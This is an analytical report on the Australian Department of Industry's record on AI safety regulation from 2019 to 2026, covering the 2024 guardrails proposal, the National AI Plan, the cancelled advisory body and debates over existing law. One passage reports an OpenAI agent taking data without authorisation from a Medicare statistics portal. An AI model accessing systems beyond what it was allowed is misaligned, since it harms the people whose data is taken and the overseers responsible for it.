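# Assessments and criticisms of the Australian Department of Industry's record on AI safety

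## What the department did on AI from 2019 to 2025

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (DISR) led the Australian government's policy on artificial intelligence from 2019 to 2025. It began with voluntary principles. In September 2024 its paper *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) proposed ten legal duties, called "mandatory guardrails", for organisations that build or use AI in ways that could seriously harm people. The government dropped that proposal in December 2025, when it published the *National AI Plan* (2025), which relies on existing law and voluntary guidance. Academics, journalists, advocates and politicians have criticised this record, while ministers, economists and other academics have defended it. In November 2026 the government decided to legislate for the most capable AI models.

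In 2019 the department was called the Department of Industry, Innovation and Science. It became the Department of Industry, Science, Energy and Resources in February 2020 and took its present name in July 2022.

The department can advise ministers, consult the public, draft policy and publish guidance, but it is not an AI regulator and cannot fine a company over a harmful system. Enforcement belongs to bodies such as the eSafety Commissioner, who polices illegal online material, and the Therapeutic Goods Administration, which oversees medical devices. A new AI law needs cabinet approval and then a vote of parliament. Much of what people call the department's record therefore consists of decisions that ministers made, or didn't make, on its advice.

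### The record in order

In 2019, the department published Australia's AI Ethics Principles, eight voluntary statements of values such as fairness, reliability and accountability. In 2021, under the previous Coalition government, it released an AI Action Plan, which was mostly about skills, research and getting businesses to use AI.

The department took up regulation in June 2023, when it published a discussion paper on whether Australia needed further rules and whether it should ban some uses outright. The law firm Mallesons summarised the paper's three levels of risk in *Have your say on the regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Australia*. A spam filter would need only a basic self-assessment, while a surgical robot would need an impact assessment reviewed by outside experts.

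The government gave its interim response in January 2024. According to the department's later proposals paper, the government found broad agreement that voluntary commitments from companies were not enough to prevent harm, and said that low-risk uses, such as planning parcel deliveries, should continue unimpeded. One of the response's immediate actions, according to the department's *Introduction to the standard*, was to develop a voluntary safety standard with industry.

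In February 2024 Ed Husic, then Minister for Industry and Science, appointed the AI Expert Group to advise the department on transparency, testing and accountability, including options for guardrails in high-risk settings. The announcement, *New artificial intelligence expert group* (2024), lists 12 members. They included the AI researcher Toby Walsh; Kimberlee Weatherall, Jeannie Paterson and Nicolas Suzor, academics who work on the law and governance of technology; Ed Santow, co-founder of the Human Technology Institute; and Terri Janke, an authority on Indigenous cultural and intellectual property. The group first met on 2 February, and its term ended on 30 June 2024. The government funded a permanent successor, the AI Advisory Body, in that year's budget but cancelled it before appointing anyone.

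On 5 September 2024 the department published the proposals paper and the *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) together. The paper set out the duties that might become law, and the Standard described similar practices that organisations could adopt immediately. In *The Albanese Government acts to make AI safer* (2024), Husic presented the Standard as a way for businesses to prepare for the mandatory version. Consultation on the paper ran for four weeks, to 4 October, and drew more than 300 responses, according to Kosterit's *From proposed mandatory guardrails to the National AI Plan* (2026).

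Husic's term ended on 12 May 2025, after his party won a federal election. Tim Ayres took over the industry and science portfolios, with Andrew Charlton as assistant minister for the digital economy.

On 21 October 2025 the National AI Centre, the part of the department that helps businesses use AI, published *Guidance for AI Adoption*, an update of the Voluntary AI Safety Standard. In November the government announced an AI Safety Institute inside the department, which would test AI systems and advise government but would not be a regulator. The National AI Plan followed on 2 December.

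The Plan has three goals and nine actions. Six actions deal with infrastructure, local capability, investment, adoption, skills and public services. By the department's count, companies announced data centre investments between 2023 and 2025 that could grow to more than $100 billion. The other three actions, under the goal of keeping Australians safe, are to mitigate harms, promote responsible practices and work with other countries on global norms.

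On safety, the Plan leaves existing law as the foundation. Most of that law is technology-neutral, meaning that it applies whatever technology an organisation uses, and each regulator stays responsible for AI harms in its own field. The government adds or changes laws where it sees a particular need. Several such pieces of work were already under way:

- A Treasury review had found that consumers have the same protections for AI products as for other goods, with minor points to clarify.
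- The government had ruled out a copyright exception for text and data mining, which would have made it easier to train AI on creators' work without permission.
- It was considering further restrictions on "nudify" apps, which generate fake nude images of real people.
- The Attorney-General was working on an updated Privacy Act.

The AI Safety Institute's role is to study what models can do and how companies build and train them, and to track the harm people experience once the systems are in use. It passes what it learns to ministers and regulators. In their foreword to the Plan, Ayres and Charlton called it a beginning that the government would refine as the technology changed.

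### How the 2024 proposal would have worked

Most of the argument about the department concerns the guardrails. In the proposals paper, the department described the existing regulatory system as "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. It argued that many Australian laws deal with harm after it has happened, and put their duties on the organisation that uses an AI system rather than the one that built it. The guardrails were meant to apply before a system reached the market, much as the rules on therapeutic goods already do.

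They would have applied only to high-risk AI. The department did not propose a fixed list of high-risk uses, as the European Union and Canada had, though it asked whether people would prefer one. It proposed a set of principles instead. An organisation would have had to consider the risk that its system would harm:

- a person's human rights
- a person's physical or mental health or safety
- a person's legal position, or something of similar weight, such as access to housing or credit
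- groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups
- the economy, society, the environment or the rule of law

It would then have weighed how severe and widespread the harm might be, including how likely it was, who would bear it and how well any safeguards worked. This was meant to keep ordinary software out of the high-risk category. In the department's view, an AI tool that fills in payroll forms from attendance records was unlikely to count as high-risk. Using face recognition to unlock one's own phone need not count either, but a rostering system that ignored an employee's caring duties might.

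The department proposed to apply the guardrails to all general-purpose AI models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, because people can use or adapt them for so many purposes that nobody can list the risks in advance. It still asked for views on other ways to decide which models to cover, including a threshold based on the amount of computation used in training. Developers would also have had to test these models for dangerous capabilities, and those training the largest models would have had to disclose the training runs to the government.

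### The guardrails applied to a recruitment tool

One of the proposals paper's examples of high-risk AI is a service that scans CVs and decides who is suitable for a job, because it can shut people out of work and discriminate against whole groups. If a software company builds such a scanner and an employer buys it, the department calls the company the developer and the employer the deployer. An attachment to the paper divides the duties between these two roles. For the scanner, the division is roughly as follows.

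| Guardrail | Software company (developer) | Employer (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Publish who is responsible for what, and how the company will comply | Publish the same for its own use, including who oversees the scanner |
| 2. Risk management | Identify and reduce risks, such as bias against women | Follow the developer's instructions, manage the risks in its own hiring and watch for new ones |
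| 3. Data | Check and record the quality and origin of training data, and store it securely | Do likewise for data it adds, such as records of past hires |
| 4. Testing | Test the scanner against suitable measures, such as accuracy or fairness, and refine it after release | Monitor the scanner in use |
| 5. Human oversight | Design it so that people can understand it and step in | Train the recruiters who oversee it to judge its output |
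| 6. Informing people | Make any AI-generated content possible to label, where feasible | Tell applicants that AI helps to decide on them |
| 7. Challenge | No duty listed | Set up a way for applicants to complain |
| 8. Supply chain | Explain the scanner's abilities, limits and risks to the employer | Report incidents and new risks back |
| 9. Records | Document data, design and testing | Document how it uses the scanner |
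| 10. Conformity assessment | Check compliance with the guardrails before the scanner goes into use | Possibly a new assessment, if the scanner is retrained or changed significantly |

The tenth guardrail would have required an assessment that let outsiders check compliance with the other nine. The department left open whether the developer, an independent assessor or a government body would carry it out. It also left open how far an employer could adapt a scanner before the employer counted as a developer, and how to reduce paperwork for small firms.

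Who would have enforced all this depended on which of three legal routes the government took.

The simplest option was to amend existing laws one at a time. Businesses and regulators already knew those laws, and the government could learn as it went. But the department expected this approach to be slow and to produce different rules in different sectors. The government could also have imposed duties before sale only where a law already allowed for them. An employer might have become subject to the guardrails through amended workplace law, for example, while the company that wrote the scanner did not.

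A framework law would have kept the definitions and guardrails consistent by putting them in a single Act, but they would have had no force until parliament amended other laws to refer to them. Existing regulators would then have enforced them with their existing penalties, so some of the same gaps would have remained.

The last route was a standalone AI Act with its own enforceable duties and an independent AI regulator to fill the gaps between existing regulators. The department took Canada's draft law as its closest model because it accommodated sectors that already had adequate rules. The Act would have applied directly to the scanner's developer. Its drawbacks were possible duplication of existing duties and the time and money needed to equip a regulator. The department asked for views on all three routes and did not formally choose one.

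### What the voluntary guidance asks instead

The first nine guardrails of the Voluntary AI Safety Standard have almost the same headings as the proposed legal ones. The tenth covers engagement with the people whom the system affects, instead of the proposal's conformity assessment. *The 10 guardrails*, the department's page on the details, says that the Standard creates no new legal duties. Much of the Standard's advice is for buyers. Our employer, for example, would ask the software company what risks it had identified in the scanner, and write the agreed safeguards into the contract.

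In October 2025 the National AI Centre condensed the ten guardrails into six practices and extended the guidance to developers as well as deployers. The practices are to decide who is accountable, understand impacts and plan for them, measure and manage risks, share essential information, test and monitor, and maintain human control. The department said it was responding to feedback from businesses, which had wanted clearer and simpler advice. The guidance has two versions, and the National AI Centre directs organisations with high-risk uses, which would include our employer, to the more detailed one. According to its *Artificial intelligence transparency statement*, the department has since moved its own use of AI to the new guidance.

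The proposal would have required the employer to disclose the scanner and give a rejected applicant a way to complain about it, whereas the guidance leaves both to the employer's choice. Privacy and discrimination law apply in either case.

### Who judges the record

Several of the academic critics helped to shape the policy that the government dropped. Walsh and Weatherall both sat on the AI Expert Group, so they know the guardrails first-hand and also have a stake in them. In *Australian Government proposes 'Mandatory Guardrails' for High-Risk AI* (2024), ADM+S, a research centre to which Weatherall, Suzor and Paterson belong, credited the group with leading the development of the proposal, while the department wrote only that it had developed the guardrails in consultation with the group. Husic, who has also judged the record, had already taken a position as minister, when he spoke against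 leaving AI companies to regulate themselves.

Ayres and Charlton, who defend the Plan, are responsible for it. The Business Council of Australia, which welcomed the Plan, represents large companies, some of which would have had to comply with the guardrails. Kosterit reports that the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, also supported the change of course because it thought mandatory guardrails could have stifled innovation.

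## What dates, speeches and released files show about delay and reversal

For years critics have accused the federal government of consulting about AI instead of passing laws. The dates support this criticism, but mostly for the period after September 2024, when the consulting had nearly stopped.

### Thirty months from discussion paper to abandonment

| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
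|---|---|---|
| Discussion paper on whether Australia needs AI rules | 1 June 2023 | |
| Interim response, with plans for mandatory guardrails | 17 January 2024 | about 7½ months |
| Proposals paper, with the ten guardrails | 5 September 2024 | about 7½ months |
| National AI Plan, without the guardrails | 2 December 2025 | about 15 months |

The process took 30 months. Each document in the first half was more definite than the one before, but in the second half the government published no bill and chose none of the three legal routes. Consultation lasted only four weeks, so it can't explain that. The government released the Plan 14 months after responses closed. Husic was the minister for about half of that time and Ayres for the rest, with an election in between.

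Parliament also waited about 16 months for the government to respond to a Senate committee's final report on AI adoption. The committee published the report in November 2024, and the Australian Government (2026) tabled its response on 1 April 2026.

### The complaints, and the reply to them

Calls for action go back to the years of voluntary principles. In 2021 the Australian Human Rights Commission called for an AI safety commissioner, but the government didn't create the post. In mid-2022, soon after Labor took office, the academics José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Ramona Vijeyarasa argued in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Government, We Need to Talk About AI* that Australia was already late. Most of the delay had occurred under the previous Coalition government. The academics warned the Labor government that holding back for fear of stifling innovation could leave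 people unprotected and still deter developers in the long run.

By November 2023 people were complaining about the consultations themselves. Information Age, a magazine owned by the Australian Computer Society, counted five AI consultations by the department since 2019. Weatherall told the magazine she saw little excuse for the delay, because the government already knew some of the laws it needed to pass. She wanted it to update privacy and consumer law and make sure public agencies tested their own technology properly. Her example was Robodebt, an automated scheme that raised false debts against welfare recipients. It didn't use AI, but it harmed thousands of people.

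Husic's office had answered earlier criticism by saying that AI was not "an unregulated area". Three months after Weatherall's interview, Husic appointed her to the AI Expert Group. But the law reforms she wanted were largely outside the department's control, because the Attorney-General is responsible for privacy law and the Treasury for consumer law.

The interim response of January 2024 got a mixed reception. Nataliya Ilyushina, a research fellow at RMIT University, called the delay "unacceptable" in HR Leader's *‘Unacceptable delay’*, pointing out that the consultation had closed six months earlier. She thought Australia had missed a chance to build a reputation as a well-regulated place for AI business, but warned that too much regulation could drive companies abroad. Her colleague Lisa Given was more favourable and considered the focus on high-risk settings proportionate. Brookes reported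 in *‘Light on and late’*, on the news site InnovationAus, that experts wanted a faster pace and more public investment.

Husic answered that the subject was hard. The department had more than 500 submissions to work through. Husic also wanted Australia's rules to fit with those of other countries, most of which were still writing theirs, and he didn't want to entrench the companies that had moved first. This is a fair defence of the first 15 months but a weaker one of the next 15, because by then the department had reduced the problem to ten duties and a choice of three legal routes.

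### What Husic promised

In 2023 Husic told the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, that he thought the era of self-regulation was over. *The end of the digital wild west*, a University of Technology Sydney article, noted his caveats at the time: he wanted to regulate "high-risk elements" and get the balance right.

Husic repeated the claim in November 2023 from an AI safety summit in Britain. When the presenter asked in *Interview with Sabra Lane, ABC AM* whether Australia would have laws within six months, he said he hoped to get the work done "in the very near future".

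By January 2024 he was more careful. In his *Press conference on action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*, he said the days of self-regulation were gone but declined to set a date for binding rules. He wanted the work to happen that year, "as quickly as possible". When a journalist asked whether anyone had started drafting legislation, he replied that the expert group would first have to outline the guardrails.

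Journalists asked about timing again when Husic released the proposals in September. One asked when he would like the guardrails to be in force, and another asked whether he was hoping for the following year. In *Press conference on AI guardrails policy*, he answered neither question directly. He said the government still had to decide on the best legislative approach, but that the job had "got to get done" and governments needed some sort of enforceable framework.

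Husic ordered a consultation, appointed experts and published a proposal, all of which a minister has the power to do. He had said in January that the government would announce the guardrails in 2024, and it did, as a proposal. He couldn't promise a law without cabinet and parliament, and he never said when one would come, apart from a hopeful remark in 2023, so he can't be accused of missing a deadline. His claim that self-regulation was over has held up worse, since nearly all the AI-specific safety practices he had wanted to make compulsory stayed voluntary under the Plan. SmartCompany's *Australia's Planned AI Advisory Body Has Been Scrapped* (2025) reports that Ayres told senators this was not a light touch, because existing law still applied.

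Husic stayed in parliament after losing the ministry and became a critic of his own party. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese launched a new AI framework in July 2026, SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call* (2026) reported dissent within the Labor Party and cited Husic.

### The advisory body that never met

The best-documented reversal is a smaller one, concerning the permanent AI Advisory Body. The 2024 budget set aside a combined $21.6 million for this body and the National AI Centre. The Australian Senate's *Current list* (2026) records that on 3 February 2026 the Senate ordered the government to produce documents about the body. Journalists reported on the files later that month.

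The department chose 12 nominees from 275 applicants, according to Information Age. Evans (2026) reported 270 applicants for the ABC in *AI body suddenly scrapped after 15 months spent finding experts*, but he also mentioned a list of 264 applicants besides the nominees, which makes 276 in total. In February 2025 Husic asked the 12 for the paperwork he needed to appoint them. They then heard nothing for six months, with Husic still the minister for roughly the first half of that time and Ayres for the second.

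On 7 August an adviser to Ayres emailed the department to ask when it would tell the candidates about "the minister's decision". The department planned to inform the 12 nominees itself and have its contractor notify the other applicants. Ayres's office agreed to the department informing the nominees but told it not to contact the others. The adviser wrote that officials could respond case by case to any who got in touch.

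Evans reports that the minister's office also prepared talking points in case anyone asked why the body wasn't going ahead. Officials were to say that the "rapidly evolving landscape of AI" had led the government to rethink how it got expert advice. If pressed on why this had taken 15 months, they were to say that the selection had been rigorous and comprehensive. They could add that the information gathered would be useful for future consultations.

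The selection cost $188,337, which paid for advertising, recruitment, background checks and independent advice on the fairness of the process. The department had its shortlist about nine months after the budget, and the nominees then waited for ministers until the cancellation, 15 months after the budget. Press accounts that describe 15 months of searching for experts are therefore a little unfair to the department.

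The money is small for a government, and the loss of advice probably matters more. The temporary AI Expert Group had finished in June 2024, so neither panel existed while the government decided whether to keep the guardrails. Walsh, who had served on the temporary group, told ABC radio in 2025 that he feared Australia would repeat its mistakes with social media.

The public found out in December 2025, when the department told opposition senator Jane Hume in a written answer that appointments "will not proceed". The emails show that the cancellation happened in August 2025, though some later accounts date it to December or to February 2026, when the files came out.

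The government's explanation changed over those months. In August the talking points cited economic reform roundtables and submissions to the Productivity Commission as other sources of expertise. By December a spokesperson for Ayres was saying that a "more dynamic" approach had superseded the body, and the government was presenting the new AI Safety Institute as the alternative. It is reasonable for the government to want in-house testing so that it doesn't depend solely on outsiders, but that testing isn't a substitute for independent advice. As SmartCompany noted, the Institute has no standing panel of external experts.

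Politicians objected for opposite reasons. Hawke (2025), the opposition's industry spokesman, said in *LABOR SILENCES BUSINESS AND PANDERS TO UNIONS ON AI* that the cancellation left business without a voice while Ayres offered unions a place in top-level discussions. The independent senator David Pocock accused the government of repeating the industry's talking points and urged ministers to listen more to independent researchers and civil society.

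### Department or ministers

The department's record looks better in the advisory body files than in the headlines. The department ran the selection, produced a shortlist and wanted to tell every applicant the result. The minister decided to cancel the body, and his office decided who would be told. The department can still be held responsible for taking nine months over the selection and for following an instruction not to reply to more than 260 people.

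The evidence on the guardrails is thinner. In 2024 the department called existing regulation unfit for the risks of AI, and a year later it published a Plan that relied on that regulation. Its officials may have changed their minds, or they may have written up a decision that ministers had already made.

A second set of files doesn't settle the matter. Under freedom of information law, the department released its briefings to ministers in *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), but blacked out passages about cabinet business and internal deliberation. What remains is mostly about carrying out decisions. One briefing, cleared by a senior official on 24 November 2025, says the government will announce the Institute the next day and the Plan will set out the government's position on regulating AI. At the request of the minister's office, the department had just drafted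 a media release and talking points for the announcement. The department's timetable for that week still included writing a plan for establishing the Institute, although the briefing describes preparations as well advanced and some functions as already in place.

Ministers publicly defended the choice as their own. In a 2025 speech that Evans quotes, Charlton said the government had decided against a single agency responsible for AI and wanted every existing agency to take responsibility instead. The Productivity Commission had also advised the government to pause the guardrails, so ministers had outside support for dropping them, whatever their department thought.

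The department ran the consultations and wrote the papers, so it is partly responsible for the slow pace up to September 2024. Ministers are mainly responsible for the 14 months without a decision and the reversal at the end. Only unredacted advice could show whether the department argued for or against the guardrails in 2025.

### The return to legislation in 2026

The Plan's adoption-first approach, with new rules only where existing law fell short, lasted less than a year in its original form. On 15 July 2026 Albanese set up an Office of AI in his own department. Its job, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*, is to coordinate the design of new national AI standards and put them into law, working closely with Ayres, Charlton and the industry department. The industry department, which had led AI policy since 2019, now shared that work with the new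 office.

The law firm White & Case, in its *Australian AI Update*, called this a significant shift from the earlier reliance on voluntary instruments. But the binding rules at that stage had little to do with the safety of AI models. Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026) describes requirements for power and water use, with more consultation to come. Albanese also said he did not aim to legislate for every possible risk, because that could cost Australia investment, according to Capital Brief's *Mandatory AI standards to hit parliament next year*.

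About a week later several ministers issued a joint list of AI safety priorities. Henry Fraser, a law academic at Queensland University of Technology, welcomed the new energy but saw a record of "delay, reactivity, and fragmentation" behind it. Most of the priorities were old, he argued:

- The Attorney-General had committed to consulting on a second round of privacy reform as far back as 2024.
- The royal commission into Robodebt had recommended rules for automated decisions in government in July 2023.
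- The government had promised a digital duty of care, which would oblige online services to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, in late 2024.

He also found it odd that consumer risks were now a priority, when the Treasury had concluded nine months earlier that consumer law was basically adequate. He thought that nobody was clearly in charge of coordinating these projects, and that the AI Safety Institute's budget of $29.9 million over four years was too small for its tasks.

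The examples are strong evidence of delay across the government, but weaker evidence against the industry department, because most concern other ministers' portfolios. Fraser also describes the guardrails as the product of two and a half years of consultation and expert advice, but the proposal came out 15 months after the discussion paper. Two and a half years is the time from the discussion paper until the guardrails were abandoned.

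An earlier breach then changed the government's position on frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a public-facing portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and took information without authorisation. OpenAI didn't tell the government until September, and later apologised for the breach and its slow response. Albanese said the direct effects were minor but that a similar breach elsewhere could be more serious. The Associated Press report *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (ABC News, 2026) said it wasn't clear whether the agent's actions had broken any Australian law.

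On 10 November Albanese announced that the planned AI Standards would include safety duties for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. These companies would have to keep their models secure throughout development and use, manage serious risks, and quickly notify the government of incidents, including cases where a model acts against its developer's intentions. A dedicated regulator would enforce the duties with financial penalties, which the government hasn't yet specified. The AI Safety Institute, which the department described in February as having no statutory powers, would independently assess the models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

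The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. One was to consider reforming the criminal law, possibly with a new offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from doing harm.

This brings back only part of the 2024 proposal. For a company like OpenAI, the new duties partly overlap with the proposed guardrails for general-purpose models, and in places they are tougher, since the 2024 paper left open whether there would be an AI regulator. But the guardrails would also have applied to anyone who built or used AI in a high-risk setting. The November announcement would place no new duties on the employer with the CV scanner, or on the company that made the scanner unless it also built frontier models.

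Both sides can find support in the decision. Ayres and Charlton had said they would refine the Plan as the technology changed, and their approach called for adding a law once a gap appeared. Fraser's word "reactivity" also fits, because the government acted within about two months of hearing about the breach, after spending 14 months on the responses to its 2024 proposal without producing a bill. It is also setting up a new AI authority, which Charlton had argued against the year before. It is unclear whether the guardrails would have prevented the breach. The 2024 proposal included tests for dangerous capabilities, but it had deployers report incidents to developers, and Albanese complained that the developer had been slow to tell the government.

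Information Age reported that several Australian AI experts had wanted OpenAI prosecuted. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people capable of testing the models and investigating incidents.

In late November a joint parliamentary committee published a report on AI. Its remit included the adequacy of existing laws, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). The AI Standards were still not before parliament in early December. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, expects the legislation in early 2027, more than three and a half years after the department's discussion paper.

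## Whether existing law and voluntary guidance are enough: legal, economic and survey evidence

The planned duties for frontier AI companies leave the adoption-first approach in place for nearly everyone else who builds or uses AI in Australia, including the employer with the CV scanner.

### The case for relying on existing law

The fullest version of the argument is in the Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), the final report of an inquiry into how technology could raise productivity. The Commission argues that few AI risks are wholly new. AI makes fraud and fake images cheaper and more common, but these harms already existed, and the law should target the harm. A general ban on discrimination covers an employer whether a manager or a piece of software did the discriminating, while a ban on discriminating with AI would miss every other method and quickly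 become outdated. The Commission's best example is a 2024 change to the criminal code that Parliament passed because of AI deepfakes. The change works without singling out AI, because it made it an offence to share sexual images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or fake.

Javaan Chahl, a professor of sensor systems at the University of South Australia, thinks it is currently almost impossible to define AI precisely enough for a court without including ordinary software. He was commenting in Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* (2025), the Science Media Centre's collection of academic responses to the National AI Plan. The difficulty is real, but it probably doesn't rule out an AI law. The Plan itself uses a definition of AI from the OECD, and the 2024 proposal was based mainly on how much harm a use could do.

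Ministers also argue that each regulator knows its own field best, which is why Charlton opposed a single AI agency. The Therapeutic Goods Administration's 2025 review of its own legislation shows how this can work. The review found the legislation largely appropriate for medical products that use AI, and identified terms such as "manufacturer" that might need amending. In his speech launching the Plan at the Lowy Institute, a think tank, Ayres presented the decision to avoid a standalone AI Act as pragmatic realism. A critique published by the institute called the reliance on old laws a gamble and faulted Ayres for not explaining how the government would manage risks that cut across privacy, employment, competition and national security.

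The Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA) told the Commission that uncertainty about new rules had created a "wait-and-see" effect and was dampening investment. Westpac, one of the country's largest banks, said finance already had extensive rules, many of which covered AI. The Business Council and other industry groups wanted the government to delay mandatory rules until it had checked existing law for gaps.

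Some of this evidence is about uncertainty, though, which a clear law can also reduce. The accounting software company MYOB asked the Commission to clarify the timetable for the guardrails and who would carry the legal risk. Montu, a healthcare company, feared regulatory overreach but said that a lack of clear rules also creates risks. In October 2024 the AIIA's *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024) had itself supported clear, risk-based regulation, provided it stayed flexible. The government could have settled the matter soon afterwards by legislating or by dropping the idea, but it left businesses waiting for 14 months.

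### Two verdicts on the same laws

In 2024 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources judged the regulatory system not fit for purpose, but the Plan later called Australia's legal frameworks strong.

The two views are compatible, because the Plan allows for amendments where the government finds a need. But the government can only find a need if someone has checked for gaps in the law. The Productivity Commission wanted every relevant agency to carry out a "gap analysis" of how people use AI in its field, what extra harm this could do, and whether current rules deal with it. The Commission knew of three completed reviews, by the health department, the Therapeutic Goods Administration and the Treasury, and told the government to start the missing ones immediately. Its report is dated 10 December 2025, eight days after the Plan, so the government had decided to rely on existing law before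 it knew where many of the gaps were.

On the day the Plan was released, the legal academics Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, listed a backlog of overdue reforms covering privacy, consumer protection, automated decisions by government, copyright and the digital duty of care. They thought the claim to have a strong legal framework would be more credible if the Plan had said how and when the government would deal with these. Goldenfein and Parker had also signed a 2024 submission to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which agreed with the Department that neither the laws nor the systems for enforcing them were fit for purpose.

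Most of the items on their list are general laws, so much of their complaint is that the government hasn't done what its own approach requires. Other critics reject the approach itself. Digital Rights Watch's *Media Release* (2025) welcomed the Plan's continued ambition for privacy reform but called for separate AI legislation, so that the government regulates systems before they hurt people.

Dana McKay, who researches interactive technologies at RMIT University, was pleased to see technology companies lose their special treatment. But she named three problems that she thought existing rules handle badly:

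- People can't delete or correct their data once a model has absorbed it.
- It is unclear who is legally responsible when an AI agent makes a harmful decision.
- The systems are opaque and don't always give the same answer twice, so it is hard to document what they did.

ADM+S made much the same point about opacity to the Commission, and concluded that Australia needs an overarching AI law to make its other laws enforceable. The Commission replied that this is true of some laws but not others, and that a gap analysis is the only way to identify which. In *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024), the Law Council of Australia had taken the middle position that current law may not provide an adequate remedy for some harms. In 2025 it supported the gap analyses but had reservations about pausing AI legislation while agencies did them.

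Existing law already covers some of the harms that critics cite. For example, Jessica Russ-Smith, writing in The Conversation in December 2025, pointed to the spread of AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is already illegal. Another ban on the material would add little, but dedicated AI rules might still help by requiring companies to stop their models from producing it.

### An applicant whom the scanner rejects

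Suppose a 58-year-old woman applies for a job with our employer, and the CV scanner rejects her because it has learned from past hires to favour younger people. The Age Discrimination Act applies to employers whether or not they use AI, so in principle she has a remedy, which is the Commission's point.

She first has to find out that software rejected her. Then she has to show that her age was the reason, but the evidence is inside another company's model, which the employer may not understand either. McKay worries that the burden of proving harm could fall on people in this position, who know least about the technology.

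The guardrails alone would not have changed what she had to prove in court or entitled her to compensation. But they would have required the employer to tell her about the scanner and keep records of its use, so she would have known to ask about it.

The Commission objects that the guardrails regulate processes rather than outcomes, and so don't directly prevent harm. The objection is reasonable for record-keeping but less convincing for testing, because a developer that tests its scanner for age bias and fixes the problem before selling it has prevented the harm.

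### Treasury's test of consumer law

The best evidence that existing law is enough is Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025), which examined the problems AI might cause for a single law. It drew on two roundtables and a four-week public consultation in late 2024. Treasury found the law's broad principles generally well adapted to AI.

A business that misleads a customer breaks the law even if it acted honestly, so it can't excuse itself by saying that its chatbot made something up. A small business that bought the chatbot from a large supplier may be able to recover its losses from that supplier. A customer with a faulty product can seek a remedy from the shop that sold it, however many companies helped make the software.

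Treasury did find parts of the law unclear or poorly suited to AI. It is often unclear whether an AI product is a good or a service, which matters because the two carry different guarantees. The definition of a manufacturer could be clearer for software. Manufacturers also have a defence if a safety defect didn't exist when they supplied the product, but this fits poorly with products such as a smart fridge whose maker keeps changing its software after the sale.

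The law's coverage of psychological harm is less certain. Some submissions raised the issue of chatbots that encourage people to harm themselves. Courts have not yet applied the rules on safety defects to psychological harm, and Treasury said only that a claim might succeed in an appropriate case.

Claims can also be hard to prove. Treasury gives the example of a shopper who buys a product on the advice of a website's AI assistant, finds it unsuitable and loses a lot of money. For an ordinary refund or repair, a consumer has to show that something malfunctioned, but doesn't have to explain why. To win damages in court, this shopper would have to show what caused the loss, and might need technical information that the company regards as commercially valuable. Treasury considered whether courts should presume the cause in some cases, as a European proposal would have required. It found insufficient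 evidence that Australia needed this, but also said that examining the burden of proof in detail was beyond the review.

In a 2023 survey that Treasury cites, 31% of consumers who had recently had a problem with a purchase and acted on it had not yet resolved it. Only 23% had resolved it directly with the business. This suggests that good legal rights are often hard for consumers to use, but the survey covered products of all kinds, so it isn't evidence that AI makes this worse.

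The review also covers people only as customers, so it doesn't settle whether the law protects our job applicant or a welfare recipient. It left out the parallel rules for financial products too. Treasury's announcement, *Review confirms consumer law protects Australians in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025), is a fair summary of consumer law, but the review alone can't support the Plan's much wider claim.

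### Whether anyone will fill the gaps

Niloufer Selvadurai of Macquarie Law School welcomed the Plan's approach. She argued that because AI has so many uses, it makes sense to look for gaps sector by sector, and that building on existing frameworks helps avoid gaps and overlaps. Lyria Bennett Moses, a law professor at the University of New South Wales, also saw an opportunity in starting from the values that discrimination, consumer and privacy law already protect and building on them.

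Rob Nicholls of the University of Sydney likes the approach too, but doubts that the government will carry it out. He sees very little political will to change laws, even when the change is official policy. Treasury consulted in 2024 on banning unfair trading practices and on competition rules that could restrain powerful AI providers, but neither had become law by December 2025. He argues that failing to make the amendments would deny consumers protection and businesses predictability.

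This argument is harder to answer than the call for an AI Act, because Nicholls accepts the government's premise. The backlog that Fraser described in mid-2026 supports Nicholls's argument. So does the announcement of Treasury's review, according to which the government would make even the minor changes "when appropriate". The deepfake offence is the main counterexample, but it dealt with an unusually vivid harm.

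### Where the $116 billion comes from

The Productivity Commission published an interim version of *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025) in August 2025, while the government was still deciding what to do about the guardrails. Its headline estimate was that AI would probably add more than $116 billion to the Australian economy over the next decade. The final report kept the figure and explained the calculation.

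The Commission began with the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise productivity in the United States by 0.53% over ten years. He multiplied the share of economic activity that AI will affect by the average productivity gain in that activity. The Commission thought the estimate too pessimistic and changed two of his assumptions.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks for which businesses use AI | 20% of tasks are suitable, and AI is profitable for 70% of those | 14% |
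| Average gain on those tasks | Midpoint of 11.4% and 21.5% | 16.4% |
| Gain in multifactor productivity (output from a given amount of labour and capital) | 14% × 16.4% | 2.3% |
| Gain in labour productivity | 2.3% ÷ 0.53, labour's share of national income | 4.3% |
| Extra GDP | 4.3% of about $2.67 trillion | about $116 billion |

The change from Acemoglu's 23% to the Commission's 70% in the first row has the largest effect, tripling the estimate on its own. Acemoglu based his figure on the cost in 2022 of building image-recognition systems for individual firms. The Commission assumed that half of AI use would involve custom systems, profitable for 50% of suitable tasks, and half would involve ready-made products, profitable for 90%.

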